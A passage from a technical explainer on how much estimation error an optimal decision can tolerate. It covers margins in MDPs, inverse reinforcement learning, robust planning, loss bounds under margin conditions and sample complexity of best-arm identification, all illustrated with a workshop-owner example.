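This is one inequality for each state and alternative action. The left-hand side times γ is the lead of the policy's action over the alternative. Each inequality is linear in R, so the rewards that satisfy it lie on one side of a plane through the origin. The policy is optimal for the rewards in the intersection of these half-spaces.

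For the mechanics, the two inequalities are 0.1(R_good − R_poor) ≥ 0 and 0.8(R_good − R_poor) ≥ 0. Both mean that a good machine earns at least as much as a poor one. The owner can therefore misjudge each reward by almost 5 and still choose correctly in both states. The general formula derived earlier, g(1−γ)/2, guarantees a tolerance of only 0.045 because it allows for the worst possible arrangement of errors.

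When rewards also depend on the action, each inequality includes the difference in immediate reward but is still linear. Tan and Hartman use this to find how far the shop's cost estimates can move before the policy stops being optimal. The order cost can rise by about 4% or fall by 46%. The penalty for owing an item can fall by about 3% or rise without limit. If both costs are uncertain, the policy is sure to stay optimal only if each is within about 2% of its estimate.

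All the tight limits come from the state with one item left, where ordering nothing is almost as good as ordering two. If the shop ruled out ordering nothing in that state, the policy would tolerate joint errors of up to 46%.

The region is convex, so a policy that is optimal for two sets of rewards is also optimal for any mixture of them. The shop can therefore check a range for each cost by testing only the combinations of extreme values. Tan and Hartman prove that the tolerance is never larger when costs can change from one period to the next than when they are fixed. Under mild assumptions, it is strictly smaller if the alternative that limits the tolerance changes the stock level at which the shop reorders, as it does here.

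### Inferring goals from behaviour

Ng and Russell derived the region for inverse reinforcement learning, the opposite problem of inferring rewards from observed behaviour. This is difficult because many rewards fit the same behaviour. Any constant reward, including zero, always fits because it makes every policy optimal.

They therefore suggest choosing a reward that separates the observed policy from the alternatives as much as possible. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the method as a linear program. It maximizes the sum of the policy's leads over the closest alternative in each state, minus λ times the total size of the rewards, where λ is chosen in advance. Multiplying all rewards by ten would multiply every lead by ten, so the program also limits the size of each reward.

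If the limit is 10 and we see the owner always hiring A, the program maximizes

0.9(R_good − R_poor) − λ(|R_good| + |R_poor|).

For any λ below 0.9, the program returns a reward of 10 for a good machine and −10 for a poor one. The true rewards are 10 and 0, so it finds the right preference but exaggerates its strength. For λ above 0.9, it returns zero for both, which doesn't explain the owner's choices. Maximizing the margin is a reasonable way to pick one reward from the many that fit, but a large margin isn't evidence that the owner cares that strongly.

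The observer's model of the transitions may be wrong, which is a stronger reason to want a margin. Komanduru and Honorio require a lead of at least 1 in every state, which excludes the zero solution, and minimize the total size of the rewards. They let β be the largest lead that rewards with a total size of 1 can achieve in every state at once. They prove that their reward makes the observed policy optimal in the true world if each estimated coefficient of R in the inequalities is off by at most β/2, which is another half-margin rule. For the mechanics, β is 0.1, so each coefficient can be off by up to 0.05.

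If β is zero, no bound on the error is small enough to guarantee that the policy stays optimal. Suppose we see an owner hire A for good machines and B for poor ones. This policy is optimal only if good and poor machines earn equal rewards, in which case it can tie with other policies but never beat them.

### Why errors in transitions are harder to handle

The region where a policy stays optimal is more complicated for transition probabilities, because they also appear inside the inverse (I − γP_π)⁻¹. A policy can therefore be optimal at two estimates of these probabilities but not halfway between them.

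The machine from the earlier example earns 1 a month until it breaks, with γ = 0.9. If it breaks with probability p each month, it is worth 1/(0.1 + 0.9p). A buyer offers 9.5 for it today, but the owner must pay back 30, in today's money, if it breaks in the first month, so selling is worth 9.5 − 30p.

| Monthly probability of breaking | Value of keeping | Value of selling | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
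| 0 | 10.00 | 9.50 | keep |
| 0.1 | 5.26 | 6.50 | sell |
| 0.2 | 3.57 | 3.50 | keep |

Keeping the machine is better at both ends of this range, but selling is better whenever p is between about 0.009 and 0.196. An owner who tested only the two ends would wrongly conclude that she should always keep the machine.

Much of the literature on sensitivity in Markov decision processes therefore studies small changes. *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model* (2019) studies how quickly the optimal value changes when the transition probabilities P are replaced with the mixture (1−ε)P + εQ, where Q is another set of probabilities and ε is small. The motivation was transport planning, where analysts estimate the probabilities from past journeys. Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, compute such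 rates of change for models with over a million states and thousands of uncertain parameters. Their method can also identify the parameters with the greatest effect, which helps analysts decide what to measure next.

A rate of change predicts values accurately only near the estimate. At p = 0, the value of keeping the machine falls at a rate of 90 per unit of p. Extending this line to p = 0.1 gives a value of 1 instead of 5.26. The same method locates the first indifference point fairly well. Keeping is better than selling by 0.5 at p = 0, and this lead shrinks at a rate of 60 per unit of p, which puts the point at 0.008, close to the true 0.009. But the method misses the second indifference point at 0.196, where keeping becomes better again.

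These methods also measure how the value changes. One has to apply them to the difference in value between two actions to find out whether the policy stays optimal.

General guarantees for transition errors can require far more accuracy than necessary. Komanduru and Honorio bound the error in their coefficients by 2ε((n−1)γ + 1)/(1−γ)², where n is the number of states and ε is the largest error in any transition probability. For the two mechanics, this bound is 380ε, so the guarantee requires ε to be below about 0.00013. But each probability could actually be off by almost 0.05, because the observer only has to know that A is more likely than B to leave the machine in good condition.

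Someone who has to act only today needs the first decision to stay optimal, not the whole policy. Hopp (1988), in *Sensitivity analysis in discrete dynamic programming*, derives lower bounds on how much the parameters of later stages must change before the best first decision changes. The later decisions in the plan may well be wrong, but the decision-maker can often revise them before acting on them.

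### The same action or a good result?

The difference between staying best and performing well matters when some actions are more uncertain than others. Suppose action A is worth 10 in normal conditions and 2 in a bad case, while action B is worth 6 in normal conditions and 5 in the bad case. A is better by a margin of 4 in normal conditions, but B is better by 3 in the bad case.

Between the two cases, A's value changes by 8, twice the margin of 4, while B's changes by only 1. A margin has to be large relative to the uncertainty in both actions' values, and a single error bound for the whole model may not show that almost all of the uncertainty is in one of them.

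The better action depends on the goal. If the bad case has probability q, A has an expected value of 10 − 8q and B has 6 − q, so A is better on average when q is below 4/7 (about 57%). Someone who wants the highest worst-case value should choose B, which guarantees at least 5. Someone who wants to limit regret should choose A, because its largest possible regret is 3, compared with 4 for B.

For the worst-case goal, there is a simple condition on the margin. Let d(a) be how far action a's value falls from its normal level in its own worst case. The normally best action a₁ also has the highest worst-case value if, for every other action b,

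Q(a₁) − Q(b) > d(a₁) − d(b).

Here the right-hand side is 8 − 1 = 7, which exceeds the margin of 4, so B is the worst-case choice.

### Choosing for the worst case in every state

The robust Markov decision processes introduced earlier extend this choice to sequences of decisions. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, use a separate uncertainty set, 𝒫(s, a), for each action in each state. The worst-case value of a state then satisfies

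V(s) = max_a min_{p ∈ 𝒫(s, a)} E_p[r + γV(s′)].

The decision-maker evaluates each action under the probabilities least favourable to that action, then picks the action with the highest value. Repeating this calculation until the values converge gives a policy with the highest worst-case value.

Suppose mechanic A is new in town. The owner's best estimate is still that A leaves the machine in good condition with probability 0.9, but anything from 0.7 to 0.95 is plausible. She knows B well, so her estimates of B's probability could be too high by at most 0.02 for a good machine and 0.05 for a poor one. If later values stay at their estimates, the worst case lowers A's action-value by 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8 in either state. It lowers B's by 0.18 for a good machine and 0.45 for a poor one.

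For a poor machine, the difference in downside is 1.35, well below the margin of 7.2, so she should still hire A. For a good machine it is 1.62, above the margin of 0.9, so the robust policy hires B. Solving the full worst-case equation gives the same policy. For an owner who starts with a good machine, the two policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Value at the best estimates | Worst-case value |
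|---|---|---|
| Always hire A | 91.0 | 73.0 |
| Hire B for a good machine, A for a poor one | 83.5 | 78.7 |

The robust policy changes only the choice with the small margin. Iyengar found a similar pattern in randomly generated problems with 100 or 200 states, where the decision-maker chose when to stop and collect a reward. The robust and ordinary policies differed in only a few states. When the uncertainty sets were large enough to contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence, the robust policy's value was about 15% lower than the ordinary policy's under the best estimates of those probabilities, but its worst-case value was more than two and a half times as high. Iyengar calls these experiments preliminary.

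Nilim and El Ghaoui's shorter paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, builds the uncertainty sets from statistical confidence regions and shows that robustness then adds very little computation to ordinary planning. In a path-planning example in their longer paper, the robust strategy greatly improved the worst-case travel time even with a crude guess of the uncertainty. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) uses the link between robust planning and games against an opponent to handle many other kinds of uncertainty set, and goals such as the long-run average reward.

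The equation assumes rectangularity, which means that the worst case for one action in one state does not limit the worst case elsewhere or later. This can be too pessimistic. If mechanic A is unskilled, the owner will find out after a few months and can switch, but the equation allows A's probability to be different every time. Iyengar proves that allowing the probabilities to vary does not affect the value of a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. A policy that learns from experience can do better when the probabilities are unknown but fixed.

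Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, object that worst-case planning may give mediocre results under every plausible model and depends heavily on which models are counted as plausible. For example, if the lowest plausible probability for mechanic A were 0.79 instead of 0.7, the robust policy would always hire A.

Their alternative is to compute the whole range of compromises between performance at the best estimates and performance in the worst case. In their example, a machine's running cost becomes higher and more uncertain as the machine ages. The policy that is best for the estimated costs has an expected cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. The most cautious policy raises the expected cost by 12%, to 18.76, and lowers the worst-case cost by 12%, to 25.68. The owner can also choose a policy in between. This seems more useful than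 a single worst-case policy, because the owner can see how much each degree of caution adds to the expected cost.

The method is efficient when only the rewards are uncertain. With uncertain transitions, the best compromise may depend on how the decision-maker reached the current state. In Xu and Mannor's example, a safe action pays 5, while a risky one pays 8 by the best estimate and 4 in the worst case. Two routes lead to this choice:

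- On one route, the decision-maker faces the choice only if the worst case has already happened. The estimate of 8 is then irrelevant, and the safe action is better.
- On the other, the decision-maker faces it in either case. If both cases have equal weight, the risky action averages 6 and is better.

Another way to be less pessimistic is to limit how many states can differ from their estimates at once. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) study this approach, known as "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice". They show that even when only one final reward can differ from its estimate, finding the best policy without randomization is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

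### Strict equilibria in games

The half-margin rule also applies to games, where the value of an action depends on what others do. In a strict Nash equilibrium, every player would lose by changing their own action while the others kept theirs. If the smallest such loss is g and every payoff is off by less than g/2, each player's action is still the best reply, so the equilibrium remains an equilibrium. Suppose two workshops can each work alone for a payoff of 8 or join a project that pays each of them 10 if both join, but pays nothing to one that joins alone. Both joining is a strict equilibrium, because either workshop would lose 2 by leaving, and it remains one if every payoff error is below 1. But the margin of 2 assumes that the other workshop will certainly join. If a workshop thinks the other will join with a probability below 0.8, it should work alone, even if it knows every payoff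 exactly.

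## What does a wrong choice cost when the margin is small?

With two actions, the value lost by choosing the wrong one is exactly the margin, so confusing two nearly equal actions does little harm. With any number of actions, the decision loss is at most twice the value error, however small the margin is. If small margins are rare, the average loss over many situations shrinks faster than the value error does.

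### Why the loss is at most twice the value error

Let a₁ be the best action, â the action with the highest estimate, and e the value error. Then

Q(a₁) ≤ Q̂(a₁) + e ≤ Q̂(â) + e ≤ Q(â) + 2e.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because â has the highest estimate. The loss, Q(a₁) − Q(â), is therefore at most 2e. The half-margin rule follows because the loss from any wrong choice is at least the margin.

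A decision-maker who has only a model can use the model margin ĝ to lower this limit. The runner-up's estimate is ĝ below the leader's, so if every estimate is within ε of the true value, the loss is at most 2ε − ĝ, or zero if that is negative. In an earlier example, the estimates were 9.3 for running the machine and 8.1 for repairing it, each within 0.7 of the true value. Running it might have been wrong, but the owner would have lost at most 1.4 − 1.2 = 0.2.

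With more than two actions, a wrong choice can cause a large loss even when the margin is small. Suppose keeping a machine running is worth 9, partially repairing it 8.9 and scrapping it 3. The margin is only 0.1, but an owner who scraps the machine loses 6. The bound still holds, because the owner would scrap it only if at least one estimate was off by 3 or more.

### Likely and cheap, or rare and costly

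If the true probability that the machine holds is 0.81, running it is worth 8.1 and repairing it instead loses 0.1. If the probability is 0.9, repairing it loses 1. Suppose the owner's estimate is 0.03 too low. When the true probability is 0.81, the owner estimates 0.78, repairs the machine and loses 0.1. When it is 0.9, the owner estimates 0.87, runs the machine and loses nothing.

*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (Farahmand, Precup and colleagues, 2014) describes this trade-off for any two actions: the smaller the gap between their values, the more likely a wrong choice is, but the less value it loses. To see how the two effects combine, suppose the owner's estimate of the value of running on has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the value of repairing is known exactly.

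| True probability of holding | Margin | Chance of a wrong repair | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.1 | 42% | 0.042 |
| 0.84 | 0.4 | 21% | 0.085 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 2.3% | 0.023 |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.13% | 0.002 |

The expected loss is highest when the margin is about three quarters of the standard deviation. At smaller margins, the owner is wrong more often but loses less on average. The expected loss never exceeds 17% of the standard deviation.

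### How losses add up over a sequence

In a sequence of decisions, the owner may repeat a cheap mistake many times. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026), in *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*, give an exact formula for the total. Let ℓ(s) be the single-step loss in state s, which is the value of the best action there minus the true action-value of the action that the policy takes. The total loss from following the policy is then

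E[ℓ(s₀) + γℓ(s₁) + γ²ℓ(s₂) + …],

where s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that the policy visits. This holds because ℓ(s) equals the optimal value of the current state, minus the expected reward, minus γ times the expected optimal value of the next state. When we add these up with discounting, the optimal values cancel except for the first. What remains is the optimal value of the starting state minus the policy's own expected total reward.

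For the owner who hires a mechanic each month, hiring B instead of A when the machine is good loses 0.9. Suppose she starts with a good machine, always makes this mistake, and correctly hires A when the machine is poor. She will then have a good machine in about 8.3 of the 10 discounted months, so her total loss is 0.9 × 8.3, or about 7.5. This is the difference between the two policies' values in the earlier table.

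The loss at each step is at most 2e, so the total loss is at most 2e/(1−γ). The total reaches this bound only if the policy loses 2e at every step, which requires every state it visits to have a margin small enough to allow that mistake.

### Farahmand's theorem

Farahmand proves a much lower limit for problems in which small margins are rare. There are two actions in each state, and the margin condition is

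P(0 < g(X) ≤ t) ≤ c·tᶻ for every t > 0, with z = ζ.

Here X is a state drawn from the long-run distribution under the optimal policy, and c > 0 and ζ ≥ 0 are constants. Exact ties don't count. As in the classification version, a larger ζ makes small margins rarer, and ζ = 0 imposes no real restriction.

Suppose the owner has many machines to decide on, and their probabilities of holding are spread evenly from 0.6 to 1. The margin, |10p − 8|, is then spread evenly from 0 to 2, so the probability of a margin of at most t is t/2 for t up to 2. The condition therefore holds with c = 1/2 and ζ = 1.

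The theorem limits the total loss to

2¹⁺ᶻ · c · C · e¹⁺ᶻ, again with z = ζ,

where C is the concentrability coefficient, explained below. The proof has four steps:

1. A wrong choice can occur only in a state with a margin of at most 2e.
2. With two actions, the single-step loss equals the margin, so it is at most 2e.
3. The probability of a positive margin of at most 2e is at most c·(2e) to the power ζ. Averaged over the optimal policy's states, the single-step loss is therefore at most c·(2e) to the power 1+ζ.
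4. Multiplying by C turns this average into a limit on the total discounted loss.

The owner's decision about one machine doesn't affect the others, so C is 1 and the average loss is at most 2e². With a value error of 0.1, the average loss is at most 0.02 per machine. Halving the error to 0.05 cuts that limit to a quarter, or 0.005. The actual worst-case average loss is e², half the limit, because most wrong choices involve margins well below 2e.

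The coefficient C is necessary because the learned policy may visit different states from the optimal one. For each policy and each number of steps m, Farahmand takes the largest ratio of the probability of being in a state after m steps to that state's long-run probability under the optimal policy. C is the largest discounted sum of these ratios for any policy. If every ratio were 1, C would be 1/(1−γ). If some policy can reach a state that the optimal policy never visits, C is infinite and the theorem gives no limit.

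C can also make the limit very loose. If the owner starts with a good machine, C is about 50, because an owner who always hires B would eventually have a poor machine 6.7 times as often as one who always hires A. The policy that wrongly hires B for good machines has an average single-step loss of 0.81 over the optimal policy's states. Multiplying by C gives a limit of about 40, but the actual loss is 7.5.

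### What the experiments found

Farahmand tested the effect on a chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95, using value iteration, which starts with rough action-values and repeatedly recalculates them from the values of the states that follow. After k rounds, the value error had shrunk roughly as γᵏ and the loss as about γ^(1.85k), so a tenfold drop in error came with about a seventyfold drop in loss. The theorem would give this rate for ζ = 0.85. Farahmand also found that few states in the chain had margins near zero.

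This rate can't continue forever in a problem with 500 states, because the loss is exactly zero once the value error is below half the smallest positive margin.

Hu and colleagues extend the result to any finite number of actions and argue that ζ is typically 1 when states are continuous. The margin then usually falls to zero along a boundary where the best action changes, and grows roughly in proportion to the distance from it nearby, so the states with margins below t form a strip whose width is proportional to t. Hu and colleagues prove this when the action-values are linear in some features of the state and the policy's visits aren't too concentrated in any small region of feature space.

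They also avoid the coefficient C by requiring the margin condition to hold for the states visited by every policy the method might produce, not only the optimal policy's states. The usual factor 1/(1−γ) is then enough. This assumption is easier to interpret, but someone still has to justify it for policies nobody has tried.

In a simulation with two actions, continuous states and γ = 0.9, they learned action-values from 64 to 512 observed transitions, with 70 runs at each sample size. The loss fell roughly as n^(−0.96), where n is the number of transitions. This is close to the rate in their theory, where the value error for this method shrinks as n^(−0.5) and the loss is therefore proportional to 1/n when ζ = 1.

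### Rare states with large margins

These results assume a limit on the largest value error, or on the chance of a large error at any given point. If only the average error is small, a few states with large margins can cause most of the loss.

Suppose 99% of a policy's visits are to states with a margin of 0.1 and 1% are to states with a margin of 50. A policy that is wrong in all the common states loses 0.099 per step on average. A policy that is wrong only in the rare states loses 0.5, about five times as much, even though it takes the best action 99% of the time. For the policy to choose wrongly in a rare state, the errors on the two actions must add up to at least 50, but averaged over all visits, this is only 0.25 per action.

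Farahmand's theorem has a version for average errors, and its exponent shows how much protection is lost. For ζ = 1, the limit on the loss is proportional to:

- the square of the largest error
- the root-mean-square error to the power 4/3
- the average absolute error itself, so the margin condition no longer helps

The theorem also covers approximate value iteration, where each round adds its own error. Errors from later rounds matter more, because each round discounts earlier errors by a factor of γ.

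The number of mistakes can be misleading for the same reason. Farahmand and colleagues tested this on a chain of 200 states with γ = 0.99, where the agent earned a reward of 1 in states 10 to 15 and 0.1 in states 180 to 190. They allowed only policies that switch from one action to the other at a single point in the chain, and no such policy was optimal. Even with the exact action-values, the policy that disagreed with the optimal one in the fewest states performed badly, because it chose correctly in a large region where the margins were small but not in a smaller region where they were large.

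To fix this, they weight each mistake by an estimate of how much reward it loses. This reduced the loss to the lowest level possible with a single switching point. When they removed the smaller reward, a policy with a single switching point was optimal, and counting all mistakes equally worked just as well.

Under this weighting, when one action must serve a whole group of states, the decision-maker adds up each action's estimated values over the group and picks the action with the highest total. If running on is better by 1 for each of three machines and repairing is better by 10 for a fourth, the owner should repair all four. That loses 3 compared with choosing the best action for each machine, while a majority vote would run them all on and lose 10.

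In a simulated HIV treatment problem, a method with this weighting earned up to 24% more reward than one that took the action with the highest estimate. Some or all of this gain may have come from the method's limits on policy complexity, which it used alongside the weighting. Policies that were too simple performed poorly.

### Errors in a value network and a predictive model

Farahmand's result assumes an estimate of each action-value, but many agents calculate these estimates from a value function and a world model. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) analyses one such method, used for robot navigation. A neural network estimates the value of each state. To score an action, the agent predicts the reward and the next state, then adds γ times the next state's estimated value to the predicted reward.

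Two errors affect the score. During training, the agent acts with a network that keeps changing, while a frozen copy supplies the values it learns from. Let δ be the largest difference between their state values, and η the largest error in the score that comes from the predictive model. Every score is then within

Λ = γδ + η

of the action-value calculated with the frozen network and the true transition probabilities. The two-error argument shows that the agent's choice can differ from the best one by these action-values only where the margin is at most 2Λ, and that the difference costs at most 2Λ. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.1 and η = 0.05, Λ is 0.14, so only states with margins up to 0.28 are at risk.

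The margin condition here is that a share of at most C·uᵅ of the states in the training data have a margin of u or less. C is now just a constant, and the exponent α plays the same part as ζ. The average single-step loss is then at most

C·(2Λ)¹⁺ᵅ.

With C = 1/2 and α = 1, this bound is 0.039 in the example, compared with 0.28 without the condition. Kolomeytsev also constructs a case in which the loss reaches α/(1+α) times the bound however small Λ is, so no general bound can have a larger exponent.

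The result depends on several assumptions:

- There are finitely many actions, rewards are bounded, and the task ends after at most H steps. The state includes the number of steps left.
- The margin in the condition belongs to the frozen network's action-values. The condition must hold with the same constants throughout training, and it counts exact ties as small margins.
- For the bound on the total loss, the training data must also cover the states that policies can reach. If coverage is less even, the proof has to use a root-mean-square version of the bound, in which the exponent is only 1 + α/2.

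The condition on the frozen network's margins is hard to check in advance, but a condition on the true margins can replace it. If the frozen network's action-values are all within d of the optimal ones, its margins differ from the true margins by at most 2d, so a frozen margin of at most u implies a true margin of at most u + 2d. The replacement works well only if true ties are rare, because the network may choose either action in a tie and those states must be included in the bound as at risk.

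More training doesn't remove the loss if the predictive model stays wrong. Kolomeytsev gives a three-step task in which a constant score error η causes a permanent loss of almost 2γη, even though every other source of error is zero. The score error increases the final policy's loss by at most 2η times the expected discounted number of steps in the task. For a task of 20 steps with γ = 0.99 and η = 0.05, this bound is about 1.8. If the task has a 20% chance of ending after each step, the bound falls to about 0.5.

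### When the choice is continuous

If the owner chooses how many hours of maintenance to give a machine, the margin is zero. A job a few seconds longer or shorter than the best one is worth almost the same, and a smaller change in length makes the difference in value smaller still. The half-margin rule then allows no error, but the loss is still at most 2e.

Suppose a job of x hours is worth 9 − 0.25(x − 4)², so the best job lasts 4 hours. If job lengths are rounded to tenths of an hour, the margin is positive but only 0.0025. An estimate that is off by slightly more than 0.00125 could then change the choice to a job worth 0.0025 less.

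Wang and colleagues replace the margin with a condition on how quickly the value falls away from the best action. In the most common case, an action at distance d from the best one loses at least (m/2)d², where m measures the curvature. In the maintenance example, m is 0.5. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the loss is at most 2ε, so

(m/2)d² ≤ 2ε, which gives d ≤ 2√(ε/m).

With ε = 0.04, the owner's choice is off by at most 0.57 hours. If the curvature m were only 0.02, the choice could be off by 2.8 hours, but the loss would still be at most 0.08. Low curvature makes the best action harder to find and reduces the loss from missing it by a given amount.

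Decision analysts call this a flat maximum. In the 1970s and 1980s, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards pointed out that in many decisions the expected payoff hardly changes over a wide range around the best choice. An owner with such a problem can often choose a convenient length for the job instead of refining the estimate. But the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best length. At m = 0.5, the loss is 0.06 when the choice is half an hour off and 4 when it is four hours off.

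The limit is even lower when the error changes slowly from one action to the next. Suppose the errors on any two jobs differ by at most λ for each hour between them. Errors shared by all jobs cancel, as before, so the loss at distance d is at most λd. Combining this with the curvature condition gives

d ≤ 2λ/m and a loss of at most 2λ²/m.

With m = 0.5 and λ = 0.05, the choice is off by at most 0.2 hours and the loss is at most 0.01. Halving λ cuts the maximum loss to a quarter, as halving the value error did for the owner's machines when ζ was 1.

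If the value has a sharp peak rather than a rounded one, model error may not change the choice at all. Suppose the value falls by 0.5 for each hour above or below 4. If the error changes by less than 0.5 per hour, the 4-hour job still ranks first. For continuous actions, this is the closest equivalent of the half-margin rule, but it limits how quickly the error changes instead of how large it is.

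In a sequence of decisions, the curvature can differ from state to state, and the limit 2λ²/m becomes useless in nearly flat states. The limit 2ε still holds there, so Wang and colleagues use the smaller limit in each state and assume that nearly flat states are rare. They show that when the value error and λ both shrink as 1/√n with n observations, the loss shrinks as 1/n if the curvature stays above some minimum. If the curvature can approach zero, the loss may shrink more slowly, but still faster than 1/√n. They verify that the error changes smoothly enough in examples of inventory control and service allocation, where the planner knows how the system works and only has to learn the distribution of random quantities such as demand.

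## How much data does it take to identify the best action?

The number of trials needed to identify the best action grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a margin one tenth as wide requires about a hundred times as many trials. This holds when each trial directly samples an action's value. In a sequence of decisions, a trial may not do this, and learning can then take exponentially many trials even if every state has a wide margin.

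### Why halving the margin quadruples the data

Suppose the workshop owner can test n machines like hers, and a share p̂ of them hold. Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent results within a fixed range, limits the chance that p̂ is off by t or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

The owner chooses correctly if p̂ is on the same side of 0.8 as the true probability p. If p is 0.9, the margin is 1 and any error below 0.1 is harmless. Setting t to 0.1 and the right-hand side to 0.05 gives n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.1²), so about 184 tests are enough for 95% confidence. If p is 0.81, the margin is 0.1, t is only 0.01, and she needs about 18,400 tests.

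The square comes from averaging. The typical error in an average of n independent results shrinks as 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many results.

The same inequality covers a choice among K actions whose returns lie between 0 and 1:

1. By the half-margin rule, the choice is right if every action's average is within g/2 of its true value.
2. After n samples of one action, the chance of a larger error is at most 2·exp(−ng²/2).
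3. The chance that at least one of the K averages is that far off is at most K times as large.
4. Setting this to δ, the accepted chance of a wrong choice, gives n = (2/g²)·ln(2K/δ) samples of each action.

For ten actions, a margin of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,200 samples per action, or 12,000 in total. For a thousand actions, it is about 2,100 per action, so the number per action less than doubles, but the total rises to 2.1 million.

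Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the results, so it often overestimates how much data is needed. If p is 0.9, 40 tests already reduce the chance of a wrong choice to about 4%.

### A smallest margin worth detecting

To use these formulas, the owner has to know the margin, which is what she is trying to find out. In 1954 the statistician Robert Bechhofer proposed that the experimenter instead name the smallest margin worth detecting and ask for a reliable choice only when the true margin is at least that wide. Narrower margins fall in the "indifference zone", where the experimenter accepts either choice.

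If the owner doesn't care about differences below 0.5, she needs about 740 tests, whatever p is. When p is 0.81 she may well choose wrongly, but the mistake would lose her only 0.1. Detecting a margin of 0.1 would take another 17,700 tests, and with 95% confidence those tests could save her at most 0.5 per machine. That could be worthwhile for a manufacturer with a million machines, but hardly for a single workshop.

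### Best-arm identification

Another approach is to keep testing until the data are convincing, which takes fewer tests when the choice is easy. Researchers call this problem best-arm identification, after the arms of slot machines. In *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, Garivier and Kaufmann (2016) consider a learner that decides after each result whether to stop and, if not, which arm to try next. It must name the best arm with probability at least 1−δ, whatever the arms' true averages are, provided one arm is strictly the best.

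One can prove a lower limit on the expected number of samples by considering alternative worlds in which a different arm is best. If such a world would produce nearly the same data as the real one, a learner that stops early will often name the wrong arm in that world. The learner therefore has to collect enough evidence to exclude every alternative, and the closest one is the hardest to exclude.

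For the machine with p = 0.9, the closest alternative is a world where p is just below 0.8. The average evidence that one test provides against it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

d(x, y) = x·ln(x/y) + (1−x)·ln((1−x)/(1−y)),

which is 0.037 for x = 0.9 and y = 0.8. An error rate of 5% requires total evidence of d(0.05, 0.95) = 2.65. The owner therefore needs at least 2.65/0.037, or about 72 tests on average. If p is 0.81, she needs about 8,400. The plan with only 40 tests doesn't contradict this, because it is reliable only if p really is about 0.9. If p were just below 0.8, it would lead her to run the machine wrongly more than 40% of the time.

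With several arms, the evidence also depends on how the learner divides its samples. Let w_a be the share that goes to arm a, μ_a the arm's true average and λ_a its average in the alternative world. The lower bound is

E[number of samples] ≥ T*·d(δ, 1−δ), where 1/T* = max_w min_λ Σ_a w_a·d(μ_a, λ_a).

In the formula for T*, the minimum selects the closest alternative for a given division of samples, and the maximum selects the division that makes the closest alternative easiest to exclude. The function d is the divergence for the type of result in question. For normally distributed results with variance σ², d is (x−y)²/(2σ²).

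In the closest alternative to reality, only two arms change: the best arm's average moves down and one rival's moves up until they meet. With two arms and normally distributed results, it is best to split the samples equally, and each average moves by g/2, the point where the half-margin rule stops guaranteeing the choice. T* is then 8σ²/g², so the lower bound also scales with the inverse square of g, and no method can avoid this.

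When there are more arms, it takes little data to show that a distant rival isn't the best. The optimal division gives the learner equal evidence against each rival, so close rivals get more samples. Garivier and Kaufmann calculate it for four arms that succeed with these probabilities:

| Success probability | Optimal share of samples |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 41.7% |
| 0.45 | 39.0% |
| 0.43 | 13.6% |
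| 0.40 | 5.7% |

The top two arms get four fifths of the samples. A learner doesn't know these shares at the start, so Garivier and Kaufmann's method, Track-and-Stop, recalculates them from its current estimates and usually samples the arm that is furthest behind its share. It also keeps sampling every arm at least occasionally, since an unlucky start could otherwise make it abandon the best one. It stops once the evidence against every alternative passes a threshold, which rises slowly with the number of samples because each new check is another chance to stop on the wrong arm.

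With δ = 0.1, Track-and-Stop needed about 4,050 samples on average in this example. An older method that samples all remaining arms equally and drops the worst ones needed 9,590. The formula for K actions gives about 14,000, and using it requires knowing the margin of 0.05 in advance.

Garivier and Kaufmann prove that Track-and-Stop matches the lower bound as δ approaches zero. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) notes that other researchers instead keep δ fixed and let the gap between the top two arms shrink to zero, which leads to a different notion of the best method. If two arms tie for best, T* is infinite, because an arbitrarily small change can make either one the sole best arm. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (2025) derives a new lower bound for ties when the learner knows how many arms are tied, and a version of Track-and-Stop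 that achieves it.

### Searching for the closest alternative in a world model

The same idea applies to sequential decisions. *Optimal Data Acquisition for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses perturbed models in which another action overtakes the best one. For this to happen, the other action's value must rise relative to the best action's by at least the gap between them. But many changes to the transitions can have this effect, and finding the perturbed model closest to the original is NP-hard in general.

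In *How Hard is it to Confuse a World Model?*, Radji and Maillard (2025) start with a neural world model, its best policy and a worse policy. They adjust the network until the worse policy earns more, while keeping the network's predictions as close as possible to the original's on the data that the best policy would generate. If the two models are close on that data, an agent that only follows its current best policy will rarely notice that the adjusted model might be right.

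Their test is a small U-shaped maze. The worse policy heads for a gap that the wall doesn't have in the real maze, so it takes a longer route. They trained a network on 50,000 random moves and saved it at five stages of training. The search needed 165 steps to alter the least trained version enough for the worse policy to come out ahead, and 1,506 steps for the most trained one. The altered version of the most trained network matched the original almost everywhere, but it let the agent pass through a wall, which gave the worse policy the shortcut it needed.

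Radji and Maillard suggest that this distance could show an agent where to explore. The maze result only weakly supports this. The number of search steps measures how much work the optimizer did, and a local search can miss a closer alternative. All five versions also learned from the same 50,000 moves, so the later ones became harder to confuse without any new data, perhaps partly because the network became more confident.

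### How an approximate model saves data

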